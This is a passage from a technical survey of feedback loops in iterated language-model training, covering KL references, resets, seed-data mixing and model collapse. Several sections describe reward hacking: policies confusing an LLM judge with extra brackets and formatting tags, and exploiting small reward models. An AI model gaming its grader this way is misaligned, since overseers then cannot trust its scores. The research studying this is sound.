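| 3 | 68% | 80% |
| 5 | 69% | 96% |
| 10 | 69% | Over 99.99% |

These numbers are illustrative, and a real grader's preferences may not be linear in the log-odds. Both loops start from the same reference, so they are identical in the first round and their difference would not show up in a one-round experiment. The fixed loop settles near 69/31, which still exaggerates the original preference.

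A fixed reference doesn't stabilise the loop if the penalty is too weak. At s = 0.15 and β = 0.1, the gain is 1.5, and the preference grows until the grades reach the end of their scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between grades can't exceed 1, so z can't exceed z(0) + 10, which is already close to certainty. The self-rewarding loop that Fu and colleagues analysed corresponds to s = 1, since its reward is the model's own log-probability. By this calculation, a fixed reference would stabilise it only with β above 1.

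Occasional resets slow the growth but do not stop it. If the toy loop resets its reference every five rounds, the log-odds grow by a factor of 1.97 between resets, compared with 7.6 over the same five rounds when the reference moves every round. After ten resets, they would be several hundred times their starting value.

### Restarting or continuing in iterated RLHF

Researchers first studied how an imperfect reward misleads a policy in a single round of training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) credit the concept of overoptimisation to the scaling laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). Overoptimisation means that once a policy moves too far from its starting point in KL divergence, its score can keep rising while its real quality falls.

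Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, extended this to four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models mostly had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers, and the researchers called its scores "gold". In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The labels therefore came from a fixed external reference even though the policy's answers changed.

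Wolf and colleagues compared several ways to begin the next round. In one, the policy restarted from the original supervised model, which also served as the KL reference. In another, it continued from the last trained policy, which became the new KL reference. They ran most versions with eight random seeds and tested on 2,000 instructions that the policy had not seen in training.

Restarting was the most robust choice. The continuing policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarted policies trained on the same kind of preference data improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. They argue that after so much training, the policy's answers had become too uniform for new rewards to change them much, even with good labels every round.

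A compromise was to start each round from a policy partway between the previous round's starting policy and its trained policy. Results improved steadily on average, especially with larger reward models, but the worst runs did not recover.

Keeping all earlier preference data also helped, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the restarted policies' scores stayed above zero in the fourth round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all methods still showed some overoptimisation.

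The KL penalty probably contributed little to these results. Its weight was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. Restarting constrains the policy much more, since it removes all of the policy's accumulated deviation and carries information forward only through the preference data and the reward model. The starting point and the KL reference moved together in the continuing runs, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

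Wolf and colleagues also concluded that the convergence theorem for performative prediction generally doesn't cover their loop, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a large change in the policy trained against it. Their gold scores measured simulated preferences about general instructions, so a safety property could have behaved differently.

### Deliberate resets in long training runs

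A moving reference did badly in that experiment, yet some developers reset theirs. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, in which programs checked the model's answers to problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The penalty weight was again only 0.0001, but the KL term came to dominate the training objective as the policy moved away from its reference, and updates became smaller.

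To fix this, the developers copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates, mainly when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Late in the first stage of training, for instance, validation scores became unstable and declined, then rose again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. Over the whole run, accuracy improved by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

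The resets' share of these gains is unknown, because between stages the developers also added data, penalised answers that failed to end properly and changed how many responses the model produced for each problem. The validation set included parts of the final benchmarks, so those benchmarks influenced the timing of the resets. But both the reward and the signal to intervene came from known answers, so the loop still depended on information from outside the model.

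Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why resets can help. They define a model's coverage by how many attempts it needs, on average, to produce a best possible response. Ordinary policy-gradient training can raise the average reward while making the best response extremely rare. This might happen if a fairly good response starts out common and crowds out the best one. The best response then appears too rarely for training to reinforce it, and progress stalls.

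In one constructed example, the original model needs at most six attempts, but training takes exponentially many steps to come close to the best reward. A KL penalty toward the original model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the best response from becoming rare during training.

Resets allow a stronger penalty in each round. If every round reaches its optimum, the remaining gap to the best possible average reward after t rounds is at most

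$$\frac{\beta\,\log C}{t},$$

where C is the original model's average number of attempts. With C = 6 and β = 1, the gap is below 0.1 after 18 rounds. A single round from a fixed reference would need β of about 0.056 for the same bound. Huang and colleagues also prove a version in which each round only approximately reaches its optimum.

Their theorem takes the given reward as the goal. Applied to a faulty reward, it would guarantee steady progress toward whatever that reward favours.

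Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with learned rewards. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model judged each policy's summary against a reference summary. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
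| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 |

Resets helped a great deal on three of the four summarisation models but little or not at all on general instructions. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed penalty weight that the researchers tried matched the resets. Since the optimum after i resets is the same as with a fixed penalty of β/i, the benefit must come from the path that training takes.

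Ackermann and colleagues propose that longer training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions, where small changes in its weights hardly change the reward. In their measurements, the reward model was also more accurate there. This could explain why resets did not lead to runaway reward hacking, although a reward model can still be wrong across a flat region.

### When a moving reference helps

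The sum of rewards derived earlier explains much of the disagreement between these results. With a moving reference, each round further strengthens whatever the reward favors. When a program checks answers against known solutions, the model puts more weight on correct answers each round, so a growing distance from the original model is mostly a sign of learning. When the reward comes from the model's own preferences, each round strengthens those preferences. Wolf and colleagues' continuing runs fall between these cases because they used fresh labels, but their reward models were small enough that the policy could exploit them within a round.

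In each case, the developer gives up the limit on total distance. That limit may be unnecessary if the developer trusts the reward, but a developer who uses self-grading has little else to rely on.

*Self-Evolve With a Reference* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) updates its reference model every round, but uses it for grading rather than in the KL penalty. One model writes mathematics problems, and a second model, which can run Python code, learns to solve them, with its answers graded by majority vote. At the start of each round, the researchers freeze a copy of the previous round's solver, which they call an anchor, and include its answers in the vote. The KL penalty still measures distance from the original base model.

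The frozen copy can push the solver away from older answers but does not pull it back toward them, so it is not an anchor in the control-theory sense. Part of a response's score is one point for matching the current majority, minus one point for matching the frozen copy's majority. Suppose five of eight responses say 12, two say 14 and one says 15, while the frozen copy mostly said 14. On this part, 12 scores 1, 14 scores −1 and 15 scores 0, so training discourages the older answer most. This part has no effect if the two majorities agree or if all eight responses agree, so it does not correct a unanimous wrong answer.

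After three rounds, the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 55.2 with a refreshed copy and 53.0 with a copy fixed at the base model. After four rounds, the scores were 56.3 and 53.3. Response scores also stayed more varied than in a loop without the copy, which gives the training algorithm more differences to learn from. Liao and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the copy's age as the cause. The benchmarks measured reasoning accuracy, and four rounds are too few to show whether the solver would settle on shared mistakes.

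A fixed reference can also limit performance even with a perfect reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study models whose written reasoning becomes hard for people to read. They measure this drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, and prove that loosening any cap on it permits a higher expected reward.

The proof relies on the fact that the highest reward requires complete certainty about one answer, which is infinitely far from human language on this measure. The last fraction of a percent of reward might account for most of that distance. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem does not establish how steep the trade-off is for real tasks. It shows that any cap on the distance reduces the achievable reward, but the reduction from a modest cap might be very small.

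### What a fixed penalty leaves unprotected

A KL penalty preserves the reference policy's faults along with its strengths. Suppose the reference policy complies with a certain kind of harmful request 20 percent of the time, and the reward favours refusal by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still complies about 8 percent of the time. Raising β to 0.5 makes the loop more stable but leaves compliance at 17 percent. If the reward is the same for both replies, compliance stays at 20 percent.

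If the reward were correct, a moving reference would do better here, because five rounds at β = 0.1 would reduce compliance to below 0.2 percent. Staying close to the starting model is therefore only as useful as that model's behaviour is good. Developers who want both stability and good behaviour must either correct the model before using it as the fixed reference or accept a weaker penalty.

The penalty is also an average, so it can miss changes in rare replies. If training raises the frequency of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence increases by only about 0.006 nats. At β = 0.1, this reduces the reward by 0.0006 points. The change would be invisible in a run with a divergence of several nats, yet over a million conversations it would mean about a thousand harmful replies instead of one. Programs that adjust β to hold the average divergence at a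 target can miss the same changes.

Kwa and colleagues prove that rare outputs can make the KL penalty completely ineffective if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t², one response in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses one time in a hundred raises the average reward by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08 nats.

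More extreme responses require even less KL divergence for the same gain. Scores above a million initially have a probability of one in a trillion, and raising it to one in a hundred thousand adds at least 10 to the average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the first of these changes would require about 9.9 nats.

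If such extreme scores are errors, the policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the original model, and its real quality may not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen in a single round with a fixed reference. But they prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit, assuming quality has no upper bound.

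Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Both models' scores for ordinary generated text looked approximately normal. One model's scores for random strings did too, but the other's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with exceptionally high rewards. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, so the policy would have gained almost nothing by doing this.

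Catastrophic Goodhart thus seems unlikely with those models, and a bounded reward, such as a self-grader's score from 0 to 5, rules it out. But the reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate that condition. For instance, a preference for long answers is a bounded error that depends on the content.

Some developers have recently dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9 percent accuracy without the penalty and 72.4 percent with it when a program checked the answers. When a small language model judged the answers instead, accuracy was 1.9 percent without the penalty and 55.5 percent with it. Smaller policies trained without the penalty learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and formatting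 tags. Penalising large gradients worked better than the KL penalty under both kinds of grading, reaching 75.7 percent with the program and 67.8 percent with the language model.

### Reversing the direction of the penalty

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The usual penalty, KL(π‖ρ), averages over the policy's own responses, so it only lightly penalizes a policy for dropping a response. If the reference splits 60/40 between two answers, a policy that always gives the more common one incurs a penalty of only 0.51 nats. At β = 0.1, this is about 0.05 points of reward, which a slight bias in the grader could easily outweigh.

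The reversed penalty, KL(ρ‖π), instead averages over the reference's responses, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of them approaches zero. In the same example, for a policy at 99.9/0.1, the usual penalty is 0.50 nats and the reversed penalty is 2.09. The reversed penalty is therefore better suited to preventing the loss of a minority answer.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, use it to prove convergence for a loop that trains a policy on its own responses. They start from SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment), in which the current policy writes pairs of responses, preference annotations mark the better one, and a DPO-like loss raises its relative probability. Because the policy writes the responses, changing it also changes the data the objective depends on.

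This dependence can make the objective non-concave. Wu and colleagues prove that the original objective is strongly concave, with a single peak that gradient steps can reach, if the policy's parameters stay within a radius B of their starting values and βB is below about 0.174. At β = 0.1, B must be below about 1.7. Farther out, the proof doesn't rule out flat stretches or several peaks.

Their version, SAIL-RevKL, subtracts γ times the reversed divergence from the objective:

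$$J_\gamma(\theta)=J(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\bigr).$$

The penalty adds curvature everywhere, and if γ is large enough, the objective has a single peak over the whole permitted region. The number of samples training needs to reach an average error of ε is roughly proportional to (1/ε) log(1/ε). The penalty also moves the peak away from the original objective's peak, and the resulting loss is at most proportional to γ² divided by the square of the new objective's minimum curvature. A stronger penalty trades accuracy for stability, as an anchor does in the linear model.

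The guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. The proof assumes that training changes only the policy's final layer, and that the algorithm moves the parameters back whenever they leave a fixed region around the starting model. This projection is itself an anchor that keeps the parameters bounded even without a KL term. The bound on the remaining error also contains a factor that falls below one only if the objective's largest curvature is less than about 1.6 times its smallest, which is demanding for a large model.

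The reference must stay fixed as well. Wu and colleagues mention that a developer could use the previous round's policy instead. Their theorem would then apply within each round, but it would not limit how far the peak moves between rounds, so the peak could still drift slowly over many rounds. The theorem also takes the preference annotations as given. If the model supplied them itself, the objective would change as the model changed.

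Wu and colleagues tested the method on a dataset that covers helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the dataset's preferred response in 43 percent of comparisons when trained with SAIL-RevKL, 29 percent with SAIL and 26 percent with DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions, the figures were 34, 23 and 22 percent.

In a setup closer to the theory, they trained only the final layer. The Llama model's win rate rose from 5 percent with SAIL to 13 percent with the strongest penalty they tried, and its losses fell from 69 to 59 percent. With a small Phi-3 model, wins rose from 16 to 23 percent, but losses also rose, from 40 to 43 percent, because there were fewer ties.

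## Mixing human seed data into every round

Human examples in each round's training set pull the model toward what people wrote, rather than toward an older model, as a KL penalty does. The strength of this pull depends mainly on the ratio of synthetic to human examples.

Suppose a model is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean, and each round trains it on λ synthetic examples for every real one. If the current mean is x away from the mean of the real data, the new training set is on average λx/(1+λ) away, and the next model learns that value:

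$$x(t+1)=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,x(t).$$

Mixing human seed data into every round gives the earlier recurrence with g = 1 and an anchor strength k of 1/(1+λ). The loop gain is below one for any finite λ. At λ = 1 the gain is 0.5, so half of any deviation disappears each round. At λ = 9 it is 0.9, and halving a deviation takes about seven rounds.

Sampling noise matters less than one might expect. If the loop reuses the same n real examples and the model's variance stays near its original value σ², the mean settles into fluctuations with a variance of

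$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}.$$

This is a third of σ²/n at λ = 1 and never exceeds half of it. A large amount of synthetic data therefore adds little random error, but it makes the loop slow to correct other errors. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that old errors fade in a similar way in image-generating models that receive a constant share of fresh data. When that share was a tenth, errors persisted for many generations.

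### A condition for stability

A neural network does more than average its training data, so its loop gain is harder to calculate. Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining on a mixture of real and synthetic data is stable if

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac12.$$

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model the chosen architecture can represent. The curvature α measures how sharply the training objective peaks at that best model, so a large α means that real data determine the parameters firmly. L limits how much this curvature can differ between nearby data points. If the architecture can match the data perfectly, ε is zero and λ must be below 1/2, which means more than two real examples for each synthetic one. If Lε/α is 0.5, λ must be below 1/3.

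If c is the left-hand side, the theorem bounds the loop gain by c/(1−c), which is below one when c is below one half. A model that starts close enough to the best one then converges to it, even if the real examples are the same every round. This result assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, Bertrand and colleagues prove that the model stays near the best one with high probability, at a distance that depends on the error added per round and the loop gain, much as the steady offset does.

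The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that exceeds the theorem's limit on λ may still be stable. For the Gaussian mean, ε is zero and the theorem guarantees stability only for λ below 0.5, but the loop is stable for every finite λ. At λ = 0.4, the theorem bounds the gain at 0.67, while the actual gain is 0.29.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the theorem assumes each model starts from its predecessor's weights. To their knowledge, no developer has pretrained a frontier model this way. The assumption is more realistic for post-training, where a round often starts from the previous model.

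Bertrand and colleagues tested image generators on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs) and FFHQ-64 (70,000 faces). They kept all the real images in every round and varied λ. Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. Every model retrained only on its own images diverged. EDM, a diffusion model that generates images by gradually removing noise, stayed stable on CIFAR-10 for all λ up to 1. On FFHQ-64, it was stable only for λ below about 0.5.

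The FFHQ-64 limit happens to match the theorem's limit for a perfect architecture, but the CIFAR-10 runs were stable well beyond that limit. In the linear model, a loop at λ = 1 is unstable only if g is at least 2. The FFHQ-64 result therefore suggests that the network amplified its own errors, unless the FID would eventually have levelled off.

### Constant shares, diluted pools and accumulated data

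Developers can hold the share of human data constant, using either the same examples or fresh ones each round. They can also accumulate data, keeping everything from earlier rounds and adding new batches. Accumulation dilutes the human data unless the new batches contain enough fresh human examples. If developers collect human data only once and keep adding synthetic data, the human share approaches zero.

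Accumulation without new human data has an expected loop gain of exactly one, so it does not correct past errors, but the error stays bounded because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data than the last. If every batch is as large as the original dataset, the squared error of the estimated Gaussian mean levels off at about 1.64 times its initial value. If each batch replaces the previous data, the squared error reaches 11 times its initial value after ten rounds. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* proves that under accumulation the squared error never exceeds twice its initial value, whatever the batch sizes.

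A consistent bias is harder to dilute. Suppose a grader chooses which synthetic answers to keep, and the ones it keeps are longer than the model's average answer by 2 percent of the reference length. The table shows the resulting excess length, as a fraction of the reference length, for a loop that starts with no excess.

| Training data | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
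| Latest synthetic batch only | 0.40 | 2.00 | Grows by 0.02 a round |
| Half real, half latest synthetic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One tenth real, the rest latest synthetic | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Everything kept, no new real data | 0.05 | 0.08 | Keeps growing, ever more slowly |
| Everything kept, each new batch one tenth real | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

With a constant share of real data, the offset settles at λ times the bias. Accumulation alone does better over 100 rounds than a constant one-tenth share, but only because the growing dataset slows every change. Accumulation has no setpoint, so the bias keeps adding up.

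Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested several kinds of model to compare replacing earlier data with synthetic data each round and adding the synthetic data to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. In each round, the models generated as many new stories as the original dataset contained. Prediction loss rose when the new stories replaced the earlier ones, and stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the stories. Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic datasets slowed the rise in loss but did not stop it, so the amount of data could not explain the whole difference between the two methods.

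Accumulation protected image models less well. A variational autoencoder (a simpler type of image generator) trained on celebrity faces still showed a slow rise in test error. The faces it generated continued to vary in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. A model can therefore lose less common features even when its average error stays bounded.

Data selection can also stop accumulation from keeping the error bounded. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies a process that first selects variables and then fits a model to them. Accumulation bounds the error only if the selection step retains the relevant variables. In a language-model loop, a filter that removed every example about some topic could have a similar effect.

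### How much fresh human data is enough

Adding some human examples to each new batch brings the loop gain below one. If a fraction r of the batch is real and the batch makes up a fraction w of the accumulated dataset, the gain for the Gaussian mean is 1 − rw. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* proves that the fitted Gaussian converges to the true one if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,w_t=\infty.$$

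With equal batches, w shrinks roughly as 1/t, and any constant r above zero satisfies the condition. The real share can even approach zero, if slowly enough. A share of about 1/ln t (about 14 percent at round 1,000) works, but a share of 1/√t (about 3 percent at the same round) does not.

Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. If new batches contain λ synthetic examples for each real one and the dataset has grown to N examples, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to

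$$N^{-1}\ \text{ for }\lambda<1,\qquad N^{-2/(1+\lambda)}\ \text{ for }\lambda>1.$$

When real examples are the majority, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data but is larger by a constant factor. Halving the error requires 32 times as much data at λ = 9 and about 10¹⁵ times as much at λ = 99. In one simulation with λ = 9, the error rose by 25 percent before it began to fall.

These results assume that training treats real and synthetic examples alike. Telling them apart can improve accuracy substantially. In a simulated dataset of a million examples, 5 to 10 percent of them real, an estimate from the pooled data was only about as accurate as one from a thousandth of the real examples alone. Developers often cannot identify synthetic text on the web, but in post-training they usually know which examples people wrote and can give those examples more weight.

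A small test on CIFAR-10 partly confirmed the theory. When every batch included some fresh real images, a diffusion model's FID stayed better than its initial value in all later rounds. Without them, FID never improved but stayed bounded. But when most new images were synthetic, improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory does not predict.

### Why published results disagree

Many disagreements about model collapse come from comparing setups that handle old data differently. *Context Collapse* proves that, for the same linear regression model, test error diverges with probability one when new data replaces old data, but expected test error stays bounded when the data accumulates.

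Researchers also interpret the same result differently. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment with face images in which FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which in control terms is a stable loop with a large offset. The original researchers called this collapse because the model had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

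The same distinction helps explain the finding that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. If synthetic data have a consistent bias, a fixed share of them leaves a fixed error that more data cannot remove. With λ = 0.001 and the bias in the table, that error would be only 0.00002. This would matter if the error were expected to keep falling as the dataset grew, but it would not make the loop diverge.

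Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation prevented any rise in loss even at a sampling temperature of 0.3, but Benati and colleagues found that loss kept rising at 0.7. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained their later models for more steps because the datasets had grown, which may have hidden some of the damage. The two experiments also used different texts and models.

### Loops in which people choose the data

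In post-training, people or reward models usually select which responses enter the next round. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) analysed such a loop with curators whose preferences differ and are somewhat random. In each round, the model produces m candidates and a curator picks one, with better candidates more likely to be picked. The next model is trained on a mixture of the picks and a fixed reference distribution, which has weight k and could be real data or the original model.

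Without the reference, the loop converges on the responses with the highest average appeal, but the outcome is unstable. Take two answers, A and B, with m = 2. If p is the probability of A and curators prefer A in a fraction v of direct comparisons, then

$$p_{t+1}=k\,p_{\text{ref}}+(1-k)\bigl[p_t^2+2p_t(1-p_t)\,v\bigr].$$

Suppose the model starts at 50/50 and v is 0.51. With k = 0, A reaches 95 percent after about 150 rounds and eventually displaces B completely. If v is 0.49, B displaces A instead, so a small difference in preferences reverses the outcome. With a 50/50 reference and k = 0.6, the loop settles at 50.3 percent for A when v is 0.51 and 49.7 percent when v is 0.49.

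Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single stable point if k exceeds 1 − 1/m. This is the earlier stability condition (1−k)g < 1 with g replaced by m, because choosing among m candidates can enlarge the difference between two models by a factor of at most m. The reference must have more than half the weight with two candidates and more than 90 percent with ten. This condition is again only sufficient. With infinitely many candidates, they prove convergence for weights below one under additional assumptions.

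The human data that protects a minority view can also weaken a legitimate preference. If A is a safe reply that curators prefer 90 percent of the time, the loop with k = 0.6 settles at only 62.5 percent for A. More rounds would not raise that figure, but a better reference distribution would. The work is theoretical and did not measure safety or accuracy in a trained model.

### Anchoring the reward model as well

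A fixed reference for the policy does not stop the grader from drifting. In the earlier example of answer length and the grader's preference for length, the loop became stable only with an anchor on both.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes a double anchor of this kind for an agent whose underlying language model stays frozen. The agent chooses among a set of short strategy instructions, and a simple reward model q gives each instruction a score. Each round proposes new scores,

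$$q'=q+\eta_t\bigl[k\,(q_{\text{real}}-q)+(1-k)\,G\bigr],$$

where G is the change suggested by the agent's own recent results, q_real is a frozen set of scores, and the step size η_t shrinks over time. The proposal then has to pass a test. For each pair of instructions, the program compares the preference implied by the new scores with the one implied by the frozen scores. If there is strong evidence that the average difference exceeds a threshold, it keeps the last safe reward model.

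The policy has a separate KL penalty toward a reference policy. It also takes larger steps than the reward model, about four times as large by round 100, so the reward model changes little while the policy adapts to it. Each component has published guarantees, but Sengupta only conjectures that the combination converges.

The experiments do not show whether human preferences can anchor a reward model in this way. They used no human preference data, so q_real defaulted to zero for every instruction and the anchor pulled the reward model toward having no preference. The agents repaired software bugs, and with two strong models the full system solved four or five more of 52 problems than a control version did. Each result came from a single run that tested many mechanisms together and measured coding ability.

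### Human examples in self-play

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added human data to a loop in which a model writes its own problems. In this self-play, one copy of the model, the Challenger, earns rewards for questions that a second copy, the Solver, answers inconsistently. The Solver earns rewards for agreeing with its own majority answer. R-Zero, an existing method, uses this kind of self-play without human examples, and its gains often stall or reverse.

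R-Few uses 1 or 5 percent (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a dataset of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. The Challenger is given zero to five of these examples each time it generates a question. The Solver trains on medium-difficulty questions from both the human and synthetic data, with extra weight on the human ones.

The researchers also compared R-Few with SPICE, in which the Challenger writes questions about documents from a large collection and the documents supply the answers. The table gives average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3.

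| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 percent | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 percent | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, full human dataset | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, R-Few with 5 percent of the data slightly outperformed a model trained on all of it. SPICE scored higher than R-Few on the smaller model and between R-Few's two versions on the larger one. Yu and colleagues took the SPICE scores from the SPICE report, so differences in setup may explain gaps of about a point.

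Ablations removed one component at a time, using the 8-billion-parameter model with 5 percent of the data. The full method scored 71.0 on mathematics and 38.9 on general reasoning. Leaving the Challenger untrained lowered the scores to 68.0 and 37.4. Removing the Challenger's initial practice in following the question format lowered them to 69.1 and 37.9, and removing the selection by difficulty lowered them to 69.1 and 38.1.

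### Anchoring or added information

Human examples could help R-Few by keeping the loop from drifting, or by teaching the model things it did not know. The ablations do not separate these effects, because none of them removes only the human data. R-Few also differs from R-Zero in its format practice and selection by difficulty, so the three-point gain over R-Zero cannot all be credited to human examples. Increasing the human data from 1 to 5 percent is a cleaner comparison, and it added 1.6 points for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller one.

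Some evidence suggests that human examples anchor question generation. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in the wording of questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps, then recovered mainly because the questions had become much longer. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed steady. A version of R-Few without Challenger training kept the human examples but scored 68.0 in mathematics, barely above R-Zero's 67.6. The examples apparently did little for mathematics unless the Challenger also learned to write suitable questions.

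Other evidence suggests that the human examples supply information. When Yu and colleagues drew them from a single subject, performance usually improved most in that subject. There would be no obvious reason for this if the examples only kept questions varied and well formed.

A loop can also sustain its gains for longer without human examples. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's Challenger kept posing problems that needed the same reasoning, even when worded differently. They penalised new questions for similarity to all earlier ones and filled 30 percent of each training set with old questions and the model's own majority answers. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score rose from 50.7 after three rounds to 52.6 after five, while R-Zero typically stalled or declined after three.

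Some of the apparent need for human data may therefore be a need for variety. But the stored answers came from earlier versions of the model, so replaying them preserves those versions' mistakes as well as their skills. Li and colleagues measured reasoning accuracy over five rounds, too few to tell whether shared errors would eventually accumulate.

A more direct test would compare R-Few with two variations. One would use the human examples only before the loop starts, so the model would get their information without a repeated pull. The other would replace them in every round with an equal number of examples from the frozen original model, keeping the pull but adding no new human information. Yu and colleagues include neither variation in their ablations.

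### What seed data can hold in place

These mixing experiments measured prediction loss, image quality, and coding or reasoning accuracy, so any lessons about values are inferences. The most direct lesson concerns how well the human data covers each topic. Suppose a developer mixes 10,000 human examples with 10,000 synthetic ones, so λ is 1 overall, but only 10 of the human examples and 490 of the synthetic ones concern medication doses. If the model learned each topic separately, λ for this topic would be 49 and the loop gain would be 0.98. A deviation would take about 34 rounds to halve, and the grader's 2 percent length bias would grow into an offset of 98 percent.

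In a real model, examples from related topics would also help somewhat, but the subject-specific gains in R-Few suggest that this help may be limited. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that low-resource languages and marginalised communities are often sparsely represented in the data and may suffer collapse earlier and more severely. A seed set could keep a model's behaviour stable in English while its behaviour in a less common language drifted.

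Seed data can also become outdated. If a new law changes what an assistant may reveal about a person, a fixed set of older examples keeps training the model toward the old rule. Replacing half of each training set with fresh human examples would close half the gap every round. Accumulation responds far more slowly, because the older data that protects against drift also delays deliberate corrections. After 20 equal batches have joined the original dataset, another 21 would have to reflect the new rule before they made up half of the data.

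For safety, developers might mix human-written refusals of harmful requests into self-training. How much this helps depends on the model's existing behavior. Suppose a model complies with a certain kind of harmful request 60 percent of the time, and each round applies the majority-vote update from earlier with β = 1. The next model learns from a mixture of the updated responses and human refusals. If refusals make up 10 percent of the mixture, compliance rises to 84 percent and stays there. With 30 percent refusals, compliance settles at about 53 percent. With 35 percent, refusal becomes the majority answer in the second round, and the majority-vote update then drives compliance toward zero.

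These figures come from a simple calculation and can't be used to predict how much safety data a real model needs. They are consistent with the jailbreak experiment described earlier, where majority voting strengthened whichever kind of reply was more common at the start. That experiment added harmful prompts without fixed human answers, so the loop still had no fixed standard. Human-written refusals would supply one, but a seed set containing only refusals could also teach the model to refuse harmless requests that sound like harmful ones, so the set would also need helpful answers to those requests.

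## Held-out human checks and outside graders

Outside judgments of the current model's latest answers can reveal what it has started to do, which seed data cannot because they predate the loop. Developers can use these judgments to stop a run, return to an earlier model, retrain on new labels, or grade the answers in every training step.

Retraining and grading pull the model toward a reference. Stopping only limits how far the model can drift, much as a boiler's cut-off prevents overheating without holding the water at a chosen temperature. In the simple recurrence, stopping ends the run sooner without changing the loop gain or the bias.

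### Stopping and rolling back

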